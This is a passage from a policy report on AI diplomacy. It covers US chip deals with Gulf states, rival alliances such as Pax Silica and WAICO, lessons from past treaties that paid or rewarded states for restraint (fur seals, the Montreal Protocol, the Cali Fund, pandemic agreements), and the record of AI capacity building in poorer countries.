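Much of the new capacity has a less ambitious purpose. Of the 84 MW in Humain's October plan, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). G42 hopes to export AI services and is developing banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. According to Just Security, there is a general shift from pursuing frontier AI to applying existing technology. It also cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, which leaves it dependent on foreigners who may not want to live near a war. The two states are holding back for practical reasons, which could disappear while they still have the chips.

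### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

In December 2025 the United States and six partners launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs to AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026, while Brookings counted 24 in September. In June, a wider group of 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which promises broader access to AI and commits them to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

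In November ten governments, including India and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration against unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology. It creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine partners sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on July 16 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Iran, Vietnam and several others followed two weeks later. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). The organisation is not yet fully operational, so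 it has yet to deliver most of the benefits it promises.

| Grouping | Signatories | What it offers | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 or 25 | Investment and more secure supplies | Cooperation on economic security, and possibly exclusivity |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 | Wider access to AI and digital infrastructure | A preference for light regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | Joint work on protecting technology | Action against diversion and misuse |
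| WAICO | 38 | Training, research partnerships and open models | Ratification; no published limit on AI development |

The draft State Department letter against joining rival initiatives could force some countries to choose between those initiatives and Pax Silica. It is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, treats Pax Silica membership as exclusive, and does not name China. Kazakhstan, which has signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO, would be the obvious test case. Reuters reported the draft in August but could not establish whether the State Department would send it.

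Neither the United States nor China asks its partners to forgo frontier AI, and competition between them makes such a request less likely. If one demanded a limit on training, a partner could turn to the other for models and technical help. China is a weaker alternative source of chips, so the United States could have asked the Gulf states for more than it did.

### Do these deals build a coalition for safety?

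Supporters of these deals can point to changes in companies' behaviour. G42 agreed to cut its ties with Huawei, Microsoft met strict security requirements to get its licences, and Humain accepted reporting duties. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal would need similar controls, and a government that already accepts them for commercial reasons may find it easier to accept safety rules later.

So far, though, Washington has used the deals for other purposes. The Commerce Department said the November 2025 approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". The July upgrade rewarded help in a war. No published term requires the Gulf companies to test for dangerous capabilities or report accidents, and the AI Opportunity Statement encourages governments to regulate less. The deals have probably done more to keep customers away from China than to make frontier AI safer.

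Even the claim that the Gulf would otherwise have bought Chinese chips was weak in 2025. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export-control bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. The United States had just agreed to let the UAE alone buy up to 500,000 a year.

The deals have put less computing capacity abroad than the announcements implied, partly because of slow licensing and the war. That could change quickly now that G42 can buy as many chips as it can afford. Just Security warns that American developers may find it harder to protect the weights of models they run in the Gulf. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that support against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

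The way the UAE obtained its terms also makes them a poor precedent. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, according to Just Security. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Either way, another government could not have obtained the same terms by restraining its AI programme, because Washington never made restraint a condition.

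The United States could still add such a condition, because G42 will need newer chips and its exemption comes up for renewal in April 2027. Members of Congress from both parties also want chip controls in the annual defence bill, which was still under discussion in early December. But if G42 becomes an American company, a ban on frontier development by foreign companies might not cover it, even if it trained its models in Abu Dhabi. An agreement would have to restrict training by location as well as ownership.

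## When have payments and shared benefits brought states into other treaties?

Older treaties on the environment and health are better evidence of whether payment can secure restraint than the Gulf deals, in which Washington never asked for any. Under some treaties, governments gave up a profitable activity in return for money or goods. Under others, they handed over something valuable, such as virus samples, in return for a share of what companies made from it. The results have varied widely. Payments helped save the North Pacific fur seal and the ozone layer, but a UN fund for sharing the profits from genetic data has collected only about $7,000.

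### Why payments alone rarely hold a treaty together

A side payment can distribute a treaty's gains more evenly, and it can change which states join. *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) separates these two roles. Payments are good at distributing gains but often poor at changing who joins, because every state still has a reason to let others do the work.

Suppose each of ten identical states can hold back from some harmful activity. A state that holds back gives up 5.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. A state that holds back alone has a net loss of 5.5 − 1 = 4.5.

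A treaty with six members is stable. Each member gains 0.5, and if one left, the other five would lose by carrying on, so they would stop too and the leaver would gain nothing. With seven members, each gains 1.5, but a state that left would gain 6 because the remaining six would carry on without it. To keep all seven in, each would have to end up with at least 6 after payments, or 42 in total. Together they gain only 7 × 1.5 = 10.5, so however they divide it, at least one would do better by leaving.

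If members trade only with each other, and trade with each partner is worth 1, a seventh state would get 7 − 5.5 + 6 = 7.5 by joining the first six. It would get 6 + 3 = 9 by staying out, since it could still trade with the three other outsiders. A payment of 1.5 would close that gap, compared with 4.5 without the trade ban. An eighth state would get 9.5 inside and 9 outside, so it would join without being paid, and the last two would have even more reason to join. With all ten in, each gets 13.5 and a state that left would get 9, so no state needs to be paid any longer.

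In the participation condition, the payment raises T and the trade ban lowers O. The ban accounts for most of the effect, but the first members to enforce it are worse off. Six members who enforce it get 5.5 each, less than the 9 they would get with free trade and no treaty, so outsiders may doubt that they will go through with it. Barrett warns that powerful trade restrictions can lack both credibility and legitimacy.

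Payments work better when states differ, because a state badly harmed by a problem may be willing to pay others to stop causing it. Payments can also backfire if states expect to be paid for restraint without joining a treaty, because fewer will then want to become paying members.

Denying AI chips to non-members could be an unusually credible penalty, because AI companies in the frontier states would buy the chips and make up for chipmakers' lost sales. The ban would still work only if both frontier states kept to it.

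### The 1911 fur seal treaty

Fur seals in the North Pacific spend much of the year at sea and breed on a few islands, which then belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. From the 1880s, Canadian and later Japanese crews hunted them from ships. Many of the seals they shot sank, and many were mothers whose pups then starved on land. The American herd fell from around two million in the 1860s to a few hundred thousand at most.

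The United States, Japan and Russia negotiated a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* in 1897, but Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, did not join, and the hunting continued. All four governments signed *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, which banned hunting at sea and gave each a share of the skins taken on land.

| Skins taken on | United States | Russia | Japan | Canada |
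|---|---|---|---|---|
| American islands | 70% | – | 15% | 15% |
| Russian islands | – | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Japanese islands | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| British islands, if seals ever bred there | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

The treaty also guaranteed Canada and Japan a minimum return when the harvest was small. The United States paid each of them $200,000 when the treaty took effect, as an advance on future skins. After that, each was to receive at least 1,000 skins a year from the American herd, even if this came to more than its 15 percent share. In a year when the United States took 4,000 skins, the two countries would together get half. If the United States banned commercial killing, it owed each country $10,000 a year, which it could later recover in skins with 4 percent interest. These payments could stop only if the herd fell below 100,000. The clause on banning commercial killing mattered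 almost immediately, because the United States suspended the commercial harvest for several years from 1912.

The treaty backed its payments with penalties. Any member's navy could seize a ship caught hunting at sea, though only the ship's own government could try the crew. Members closed their ports to the hunters and refused to import skins without an official mark. London was the main market for sealskins, so a crew sailing under a nonmember's flag would have had trouble selling its catch.

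The fur seal herd recovered to well over a million. Japan left in 1941, complaining that the seals ate too many fish. The *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* (1957) revived the arrangement among Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States, and lasted until October 1984.

The treaty worked mainly because restraint increased what the parties had to share. Once the wasteful hunt ended, the herd grew and there were more skins to divide. This is only partly true of AI. A government that drops a national frontier project saves a great deal of money, and companies elsewhere can serve its citizens with models they have already trained. But a promise not to compete would hardly raise those companies' profits if the country had little chance of competing anyway. The frontier states would therefore have much less to share than the owners of the seal islands did,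 unless the states holding back were serious competitors.

Delivery was also simpler. A Canadian agent collected the skins at the islands each season, and nobody could switch them off afterwards.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Rich countries made and used most of these chemicals, but China and India planned to increase production so that hundreds of millions more households could own a refrigerator. That increase could have cancelled out much of what the treaty's members achieved.

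The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, including refrigerators and air conditioners. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992, chiefly to protect that trade.

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without money. At a 1990 meeting in London, members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of switching to safer chemicals. Donors offered $160 million for the first three years, plus up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement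 Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to both the promised payments and the shrinking market for its CFCs. The trade ban alone had not been enough in the two or three years before the fund was created, but both were in place by the time India joined, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The rule on incremental costs kept the payments fairly small. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $1.5 million on new equipment that saves it $300,000 in running costs. The incremental cost is $1.2 million. If foreigners own a quarter of the factory, the fund leaves out their share and pays $900,000. The fund does not pay to convert production lines installed after July 25, 1995, so companies have no incentive to build a factory just to be paid for converting it. It pays larger grants in instalments and can reduce the next one if a country misses its targets.

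Donors had paid more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund by the early 2020s, a modest sum for a worldwide change in industry. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the protocol's Ozone Secretariat.

The fund is now shrinking. In November 2026, members meeting in Kigali agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of it is new, and the rest is unspent money from earlier years. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers 41 to 57 percent of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate. The unspent money suggests that recipients have been slow to carry out projects, so the cut may do less harm than it appears to. Still, even the most successful fund of this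 sort needs new money from its donors every three years, long after the recipients have closed their CFC factories.

This system was manageable because its costs could be measured, which is harder to do for AI. A factory owner can produce invoices for new equipment, but a country has no such record of what it loses by never having an AI industry. Negotiators could instead cover a narrower cost, such as fitting a planned data centre with chips that can run models but are poor at training them. They could also copy the cut-off date and pay only for projects that existed before the negotiations began.

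Members of the protocol could also keep using refrigerators, because companies had developed substitutes for CFCs. For AI, the substitute would be someone else's model, which does much of the same work but leaves the user far more dependent on the supplier than buying a substitute chemical does.

Scientists can also check countries' reports under the protocol by measuring the air, an advantage AI negotiators can't copy because secret training runs leave nothing in the air to measure. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. The Kigali meeting discussed a similar gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas.

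### A trade penalty in a weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer guide to AI than refrigerators are, because it deals with a technology that has military uses. Wasil and colleagues note that the organisation that runs it supports members' peaceful chemistry to encourage states to join. Since 2000, the convention has also barred members from trading certain chemicals, including some that have ordinary industrial uses, with non-members. American chemical companies feared this rule and urged the Senate to ratify the convention.

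The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, but later used chemical weapons. As with the nuclear treaty, benefits and trade penalties seem to have influenced governments that cared about commerce, but had little effect on those most worried about their survival. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the convention bans the weapons for everyone, so members did not have to accept a few states keeping them.

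### Climate finance

The 1992 UN climate convention borrowed the language of incremental costs from the ozone agreement, but it never had a comparable penalty for staying out or a fund with fixed contributions. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that they first reached the target in 2022, with $115.9 billion. Most of this was loans, and the charity Oxfam estimated the true value of the support at no more than $35 billion. Both figures could be right, because governments had never agreed whether a loan should count in full.

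A further promise, made in 2024, was for at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and India's delegate rejected the deal minutes after the chair declared it adopted. Before the November 2026 climate conference in Turkey, Thwaites (2026), in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*, hoped that governments could move from negotiating finance goals to meeting them. At the conference, governments agreed on some technical matters, including a work programme on finance, but not on the main political decision, the Antalya Pact, according to Stiell (2026) in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. Donors are also cutting back. *Multilateral climate funds* (Eckstein, 2026) reports that Germany missed its target of €6 billion in 2025.

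Developed countries also failed to keep their promise of at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), an account of that October's biodiversity conference in Yerevan, Armenia. Some large economies wanted more countries to pay. After two weeks of argument, governments agreed that a country that isn't yet a donor may "signal interest" in becoming one.

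Climate treaties also did little to punish countries that failed to cut emissions. Canada left the 1997 Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, and faced no penalty. Barrett, quoted in Inside Climate News, contrasts two decisions by India. India gave up its plans for CFCs in 1992 under pressure from both payments and trade, but when it announced in 2015 that it planned to double coal production, other governments "just pretty much shrugged".

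The comparison is somewhat unfair to climate negotiators, who are trying to change the world's entire energy supply. AI falls between the two cases. Few companies build frontier models, as few made CFCs, but a country may come to use AI throughout its economy, as it does energy. Barrett recommends splitting the climate problem into separate, linked agreements, because one large treaty is only as enforceable as its weakest part. This seems good advice for AI as well. States could enforce a limit on large clusters of chips fairly strictly before they knew how to police distillation or small training runs.

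An AI bargain could easily repeat the argument about what counts as a contribution. If a company gave a foreign health ministry free use of a model, the company's government might value the gift at list price, even though the service cost far less to provide. Ministries would do better to ask for quantities they can check, such as a number of chip-hours or tokens each month.

Climate finance shows how paying for restraint can go wrong. From about 2005, factories in China and India could sell carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some factories appear to have made extra refrigerant to have more waste gas to destroy. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. A generous AI bargain might likewise lead a government to start a frontier project so that others would pay it to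 stop.

### Genetic resources and the Cali Fund

Under the Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010, a company that wants to study a plant or microbe from another country must first get that country's consent and agree to share the benefits, such as royalties, training or joint research. The protocol took effect in 2014, but the United States, which has a large drug industry, has not joined.

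Some companies had made such deals long before. In 1991 the American drug company Merck paid INBio, a research institute in Costa Rica, about $1 million for samples of plants, insects and microbes, and promised royalties on any drug that resulted. The samples did not lead to a blockbuster drug.

A country can bargain in this way only if it controls something the company needs. Many species live in more than one country, and foreign museums and seed banks already hold samples of many others. Cheap gene sequencing weakened poorer countries' position further, because a company can often work from a genetic sequence published in an open database instead of asking for a sample.

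The Cali Fund was supposed to solve this problem. Governments created it at a biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, and it opened in February 2025. It asks companies that profit from genetic sequence data to pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. Half the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year.

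By October 20, 2026, the UN biodiversity fund had received $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists all three contributors: the British firms Prozomix ($5,000) and TierraViva AI ($1,000), and the Belgian firm E-BIOM ($1,085). Two others had pledged a total of $3,571.

Companies don't have to pay into the fund, and those that do give an advantage to competitors that don't. No country has passed a law to encourage contributions. Companies also complain that they might have to pay twice, since a certificate from the fund may not satisfy national laws on genetic resources. An industry federation argues that the fund misunderstands how drug companies use the data.

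Even the basic rules are unsettled. At the Yerevan conference, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether a company should pay on all its revenue or only on products that use the data. The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the two rates but called them "indicative" and proposed a working group to develop the system further. The draft would have let the fund make early payments once it held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

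The Windfall Clause is also voluntary, though a company that signed it would be legally required to pay. The Cali Fund's record suggests that few companies would sign unless their competitors did too.

AI developers have already collected most of the public text and images they need, much as drug companies already have the sequences. Poorer countries may have a fair claim to a share of the profits from that material, but they can't withhold it now. They would have to bargain with things companies still need, such as new medical data, minerals, sites for data centres or access to their markets. Few of the poorest countries have much of these, though some have minerals.

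### Indonesia's flu samples and the 2011 framework

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers always need new samples. For decades, countries sent samples free of charge to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), and the laboratories passed suitable viruses on to companies.

Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007. It had more human deaths from the virus than almost any other country, and its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that companies would sell the vaccine at prices Indonesians could not afford. Many health experts thought it reckless to withhold a virus that might cause a pandemic. Doing so put Indonesians and others at risk, but it did get other governments to negotiate.

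The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in May 2011. It isn't a treaty, but companies that receive viruses from the network sign binding contracts with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of its vaccine production during a pandemic, reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. A company that made 500 million doses and chose the first two would owe WHO at least 50 million free doses and at least another 50 million at an affordable price.

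WHO has signed such contracts with most of the large flu vaccine makers and should receive hundreds of millions of doses from them in a pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, about $28 million a year when the framework began. That money has been arriving since 2012 and pays for laboratories and preparation in poorer countries.

There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether the doses would arrive. A company's contract does not bind the government of the country where its factory is. During the Covid-19 pandemic, India held back vaccines that an Indian manufacturer owed to COVAX, the international programme supplying poorer countries. The American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in much the same way. The framework's other weakness is that a company that can make a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may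 not need a sample from the network, so it may have no contract.

The framework has still achieved far more than the Cali Fund, probably mainly because companies need new viruses every year and have to sign before they receive them. An AI agreement could easily copy the requirement to sign first. A frontier developer could contract to reserve a fixed share of its computing capacity for states that hold back on AI development, and inspectors could check that share more easily than they could check profits. The developer's home government would also have to sign.

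States that forgo frontier AI development would find it hard to offer something that frontier developers need every year, except for chip suppliers such as the Netherlands and South Korea. Most would offer only their own restraint, which frontier states will value less as their lead grows.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 led governments to attempt a similar exchange for other diseases. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. At least half of that would be free and the rest affordable. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

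Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement left the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing to an annex. Governments can't sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The members failed to finish the annex by May 2026 and gave themselves another year.

The main dispute is about contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, most of them developing, proposed standard contracts that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable duties from the start (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system. Developing countries won part of this argument in May, when the extended mandate called for "legally binding contracts to be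 negotiated and signed with WHO". The terms of those contracts are still undecided.

In July, African countries and the EU each presented a model. Under the African plan, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would accept binding duties early. The EU's plan would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several forms of access. The plans have more in common than the dispute suggests, including a network of laboratories under WHO, binding contracts, and permanent identifiers that would let people trace a sample and its sequence. Developing countries have good reason to care about the remaining differences, because open databases weakened their position under the Nagoya Protocol.

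Nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September round called for contracts (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*), but the round ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, described a calm meeting in which views were converging, but negotiators had still not settled whether to exclude influenza viruses, which already have their own framework. After another round in November, governments repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). As of December 2026, the annex is unfinished, so the agreement is not in force and does not oblige any company to supply doses.

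Governments could postpone the annex, the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement, without losing their bargaining position, because a country that dislikes it can still refuse to sign and negotiate over its next pathogen sample. A state that closed its AI programme in return for a general promise would lose its bargaining position, so it would need signed supply contracts first.

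## What has AI capacity building delivered?

Guaranteed access to AI is of little use to a school without electricity. Capacity building means helping a country acquire what it needs to use AI well and, if it wishes, to adapt or build it. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres divided these needs into foundations (compute, data, models and skills) and enablers (a national strategy and international cooperation). Poorer states would probably expect such help under any bargain over AI. Governments, banks and companies have already promised a lot of this help, but there is little public evidence that they have delivered it. Most of the measured benefits come from small tools that do not need a frontier model.

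### What poorer countries lack

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, about 32 percent of rural schools had no regular electricity, 68 percent had no consistent internet access, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that about two billion people, or 24 percent of the world's population, were still offline in 2026.

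Between April and June 2026, 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2 percent in the Global South. Use in the poorest countries is far below the Southern average. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with only 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Those figures exclude people who were offline.

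The compute gap is even wider. The World Bank expects five American cloud companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's annual output. A country that only wants to use or adapt existing models can rent compute, so it needs electricity and an internet connection more than a large data centre.

Governments also lack people who can choose and test AI systems. By June 2026 more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but of 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had. A strategy is a weak measure of capacity, since a consultant can write one in a few months, but the lack of one suggests that few officials work on AI.

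Language is another obstacle. According to Boechat, models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* explains that users can also get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A supplier that gave every country the same hosted model would therefore give some of them a less useful and less safe product.

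### Will AI widen the gap between countries?

AI could meaningfully raise productivity in a fairly similar share of jobs in developing and high-income economies, 16.2 percent and 18.7 percent respectively, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). A smaller share of jobs in developing economies is at risk of automation by generative AI, 4.5 percent compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones.

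Adoption is much less equal. If adoption rates and the mix of jobs stay as they are, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to slower adoption. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones.

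Developing countries would then be richer than without AI but would catch up more slowly. The ratio of advanced to developing economies' output would halve in about 25 years at the growth rates without AI, and in about 56 years with AI. These figures extend a ten-year forecast much further than the World Bank did, so they show only how large the effect could be.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund similarly estimated in a 2025 working paper that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. They thought better preparation and access to technology would narrow the difference but probably not remove it.

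Both forecasts depend on how fast poorer countries adopt AI, which is hard to predict. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. AI could also take away work that rich countries now send abroad. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, though other studies have found that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect on it.

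### Promises and payments

In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Guterres's 2025 report suggested spending an initial $1–3 billion over two to four years, mainly on countries with almost no AI capacity. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue (Guterres, in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*).

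He named no donors. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, still called the fund "proposed" in its July *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). As of December, there appears to be no public record of anyone pledging or contributing money to it.

Even if donors paid the full $3 billion, the fund would be modest. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, have no coastline or are small islands. An equal split would give each about $33 million, enough to train officials, collect data and rent some computing power. The whole fund would buy roughly one cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

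Guterres's report listed several ways to raise the money. Technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions, so raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions. The report compared this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But governments required airlines to collect that charge, while the platforms could choose to pay nothing, like the companies that have left the Cali Fund almost empty. Another option is to issue bonds like those that pay for vaccines. Donor governments would make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors would provide the money upfront. This looks more dependable, provided some governments are willing to sign.

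The same report warned that several other funding announcements had no clear source of money. It added that even a planned $60 billion fund for Africa might leave 48 vulnerable states in other regions without support.

The United States launched a partnership with AI companies in September 2024, with commitments of over $100 million. Much of the companies' help was in kind, such as Amazon's $10 million in cloud credits and Anthropic's $1 million worth of Claude use, according to Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap*. It is unclear what became of the partnership. The Biden administration left office four months after the launch, and the Trump administration closed the main American aid agency in 2025 and turned to promoting exports of American AI.

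China has made capacity building part of its diplomacy. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on it in July 2024, and that September it promised to hold ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The target counts courses held, so meeting it would show little about what participants did afterwards. China also joined a UN-supported network of institutions that help developing countries build AI capacity. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that fourteen countries had nominated institutions by February 2026, and Karim's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports that more than 20 had agreed to contribute by July.

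Newer programmes have larger targets. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme aim to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 through their AI 10 Billion Initiative. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that they began implementing it in October 2026, starting with five countries. In development finance, "mobilise" usually covers loans and private investment as well as grants, so the countries may have to repay part of the money. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Both the initiative and the pledge are too recent to have produced results.

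Governments discussed these problems at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, but their summary doesn't commit anyone to fund it. The next session is not until May 2027.

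### Which programmes have measured results?

Guterres's 2025 report credited a German programme that trains officials in AI policy with a success rate of over 87 percent, meaning the share of graduates who had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure is hard to interpret, because if ten officials from one ministry took the course and their country later adopted a strategy, all ten might count as successes, even if the government would have adopted it without the training. The figure also does not show whether the strategies left any patients, pupils or farmers better off.

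Good evidence is scarce even for individual tools. A review cited by the World Bank started with 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and providers in a low-resource setting, and only 17 could show that the tool caused a change in health, quality of care or efficiency. The World Bank's report also describes tests in other fields, which had mixed results.

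| Tool | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | Maths tutoring by text message | Nearly a year's learning from an hour a week over eight months, for about $5 a pupil |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Health advice for mothers | More knowledge and more visits for care, in a randomised trial at 40 facilities |
| AI weather forecasts, Telangana, India | Help with planting and investment | Some farmers spent up to a third more on their farms; others saved up to $560 |
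| Eye-disease screening, Bangladesh | Finding a complication of diabetes | Nearly 40 percent more patients screened each day |
| WhatsApp business adviser, Kenya | Advice for small firms | Helped only firms that were already doing well |
| Mobile-phone data, Bangladesh | Finding poor households for cash transfers | Less accurate than traditional methods |

Most of the successful tools do one job, and several work on a basic phone. Governments in poorer countries rely mainly on predictive AI, which forecasts events or sorts cases, and much less on models that write text. Early access to frontier models would add little for these uses. That conclusion may change, because trials take years and so test an older generation of AI. Rural clinics might gain a great deal from a model that could reliably do a doctor's work in the local language, but no trial has yet shown this.

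The failures often came from a poor match with local conditions. One eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Ordinary engineering can matter as much as AI. In Mali, a more reliable version of their app made health workers more than twice as likely to complete their minimum number of home visits.

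The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, drew similar conclusions in a November 2026 brief on capacity building. It found documented benefits from purpose-built tools in health and agriculture. It recommended that countries work with native speakers to create tests in their own languages, and that they build institutions that can evaluate AI before public services use it. Rich countries often skip this evaluation too. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83 percent of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment.

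According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised that a country can use existing systems, adapt open models or build its own. It considered data the most reusable investment, because a good collection of local speech or medical records can improve many models, but found that data currently attracts the least money. Adapting a language model can be fairly cheap if a country combines an open model, rented compute and local data. A country could follow this advice while giving up frontier AI, but not under a complete ban on open-weight models.

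### Is any of this help conditional on restraint?

None of these programmes appears to require a country to forgo frontier AI. The UN's plan would, if anything, reward movement towards it. Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4, and describes how to move up each tier. Reaching tier 4 means learning to train large models and investing in advanced hardware and frontier research. The report also suggests paying grants as countries reach agreed milestones, on the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. A nonproliferation agreement could pay grants in the same way, but it would have to keep countries at tier 3 or below and pay them for passing inspections.

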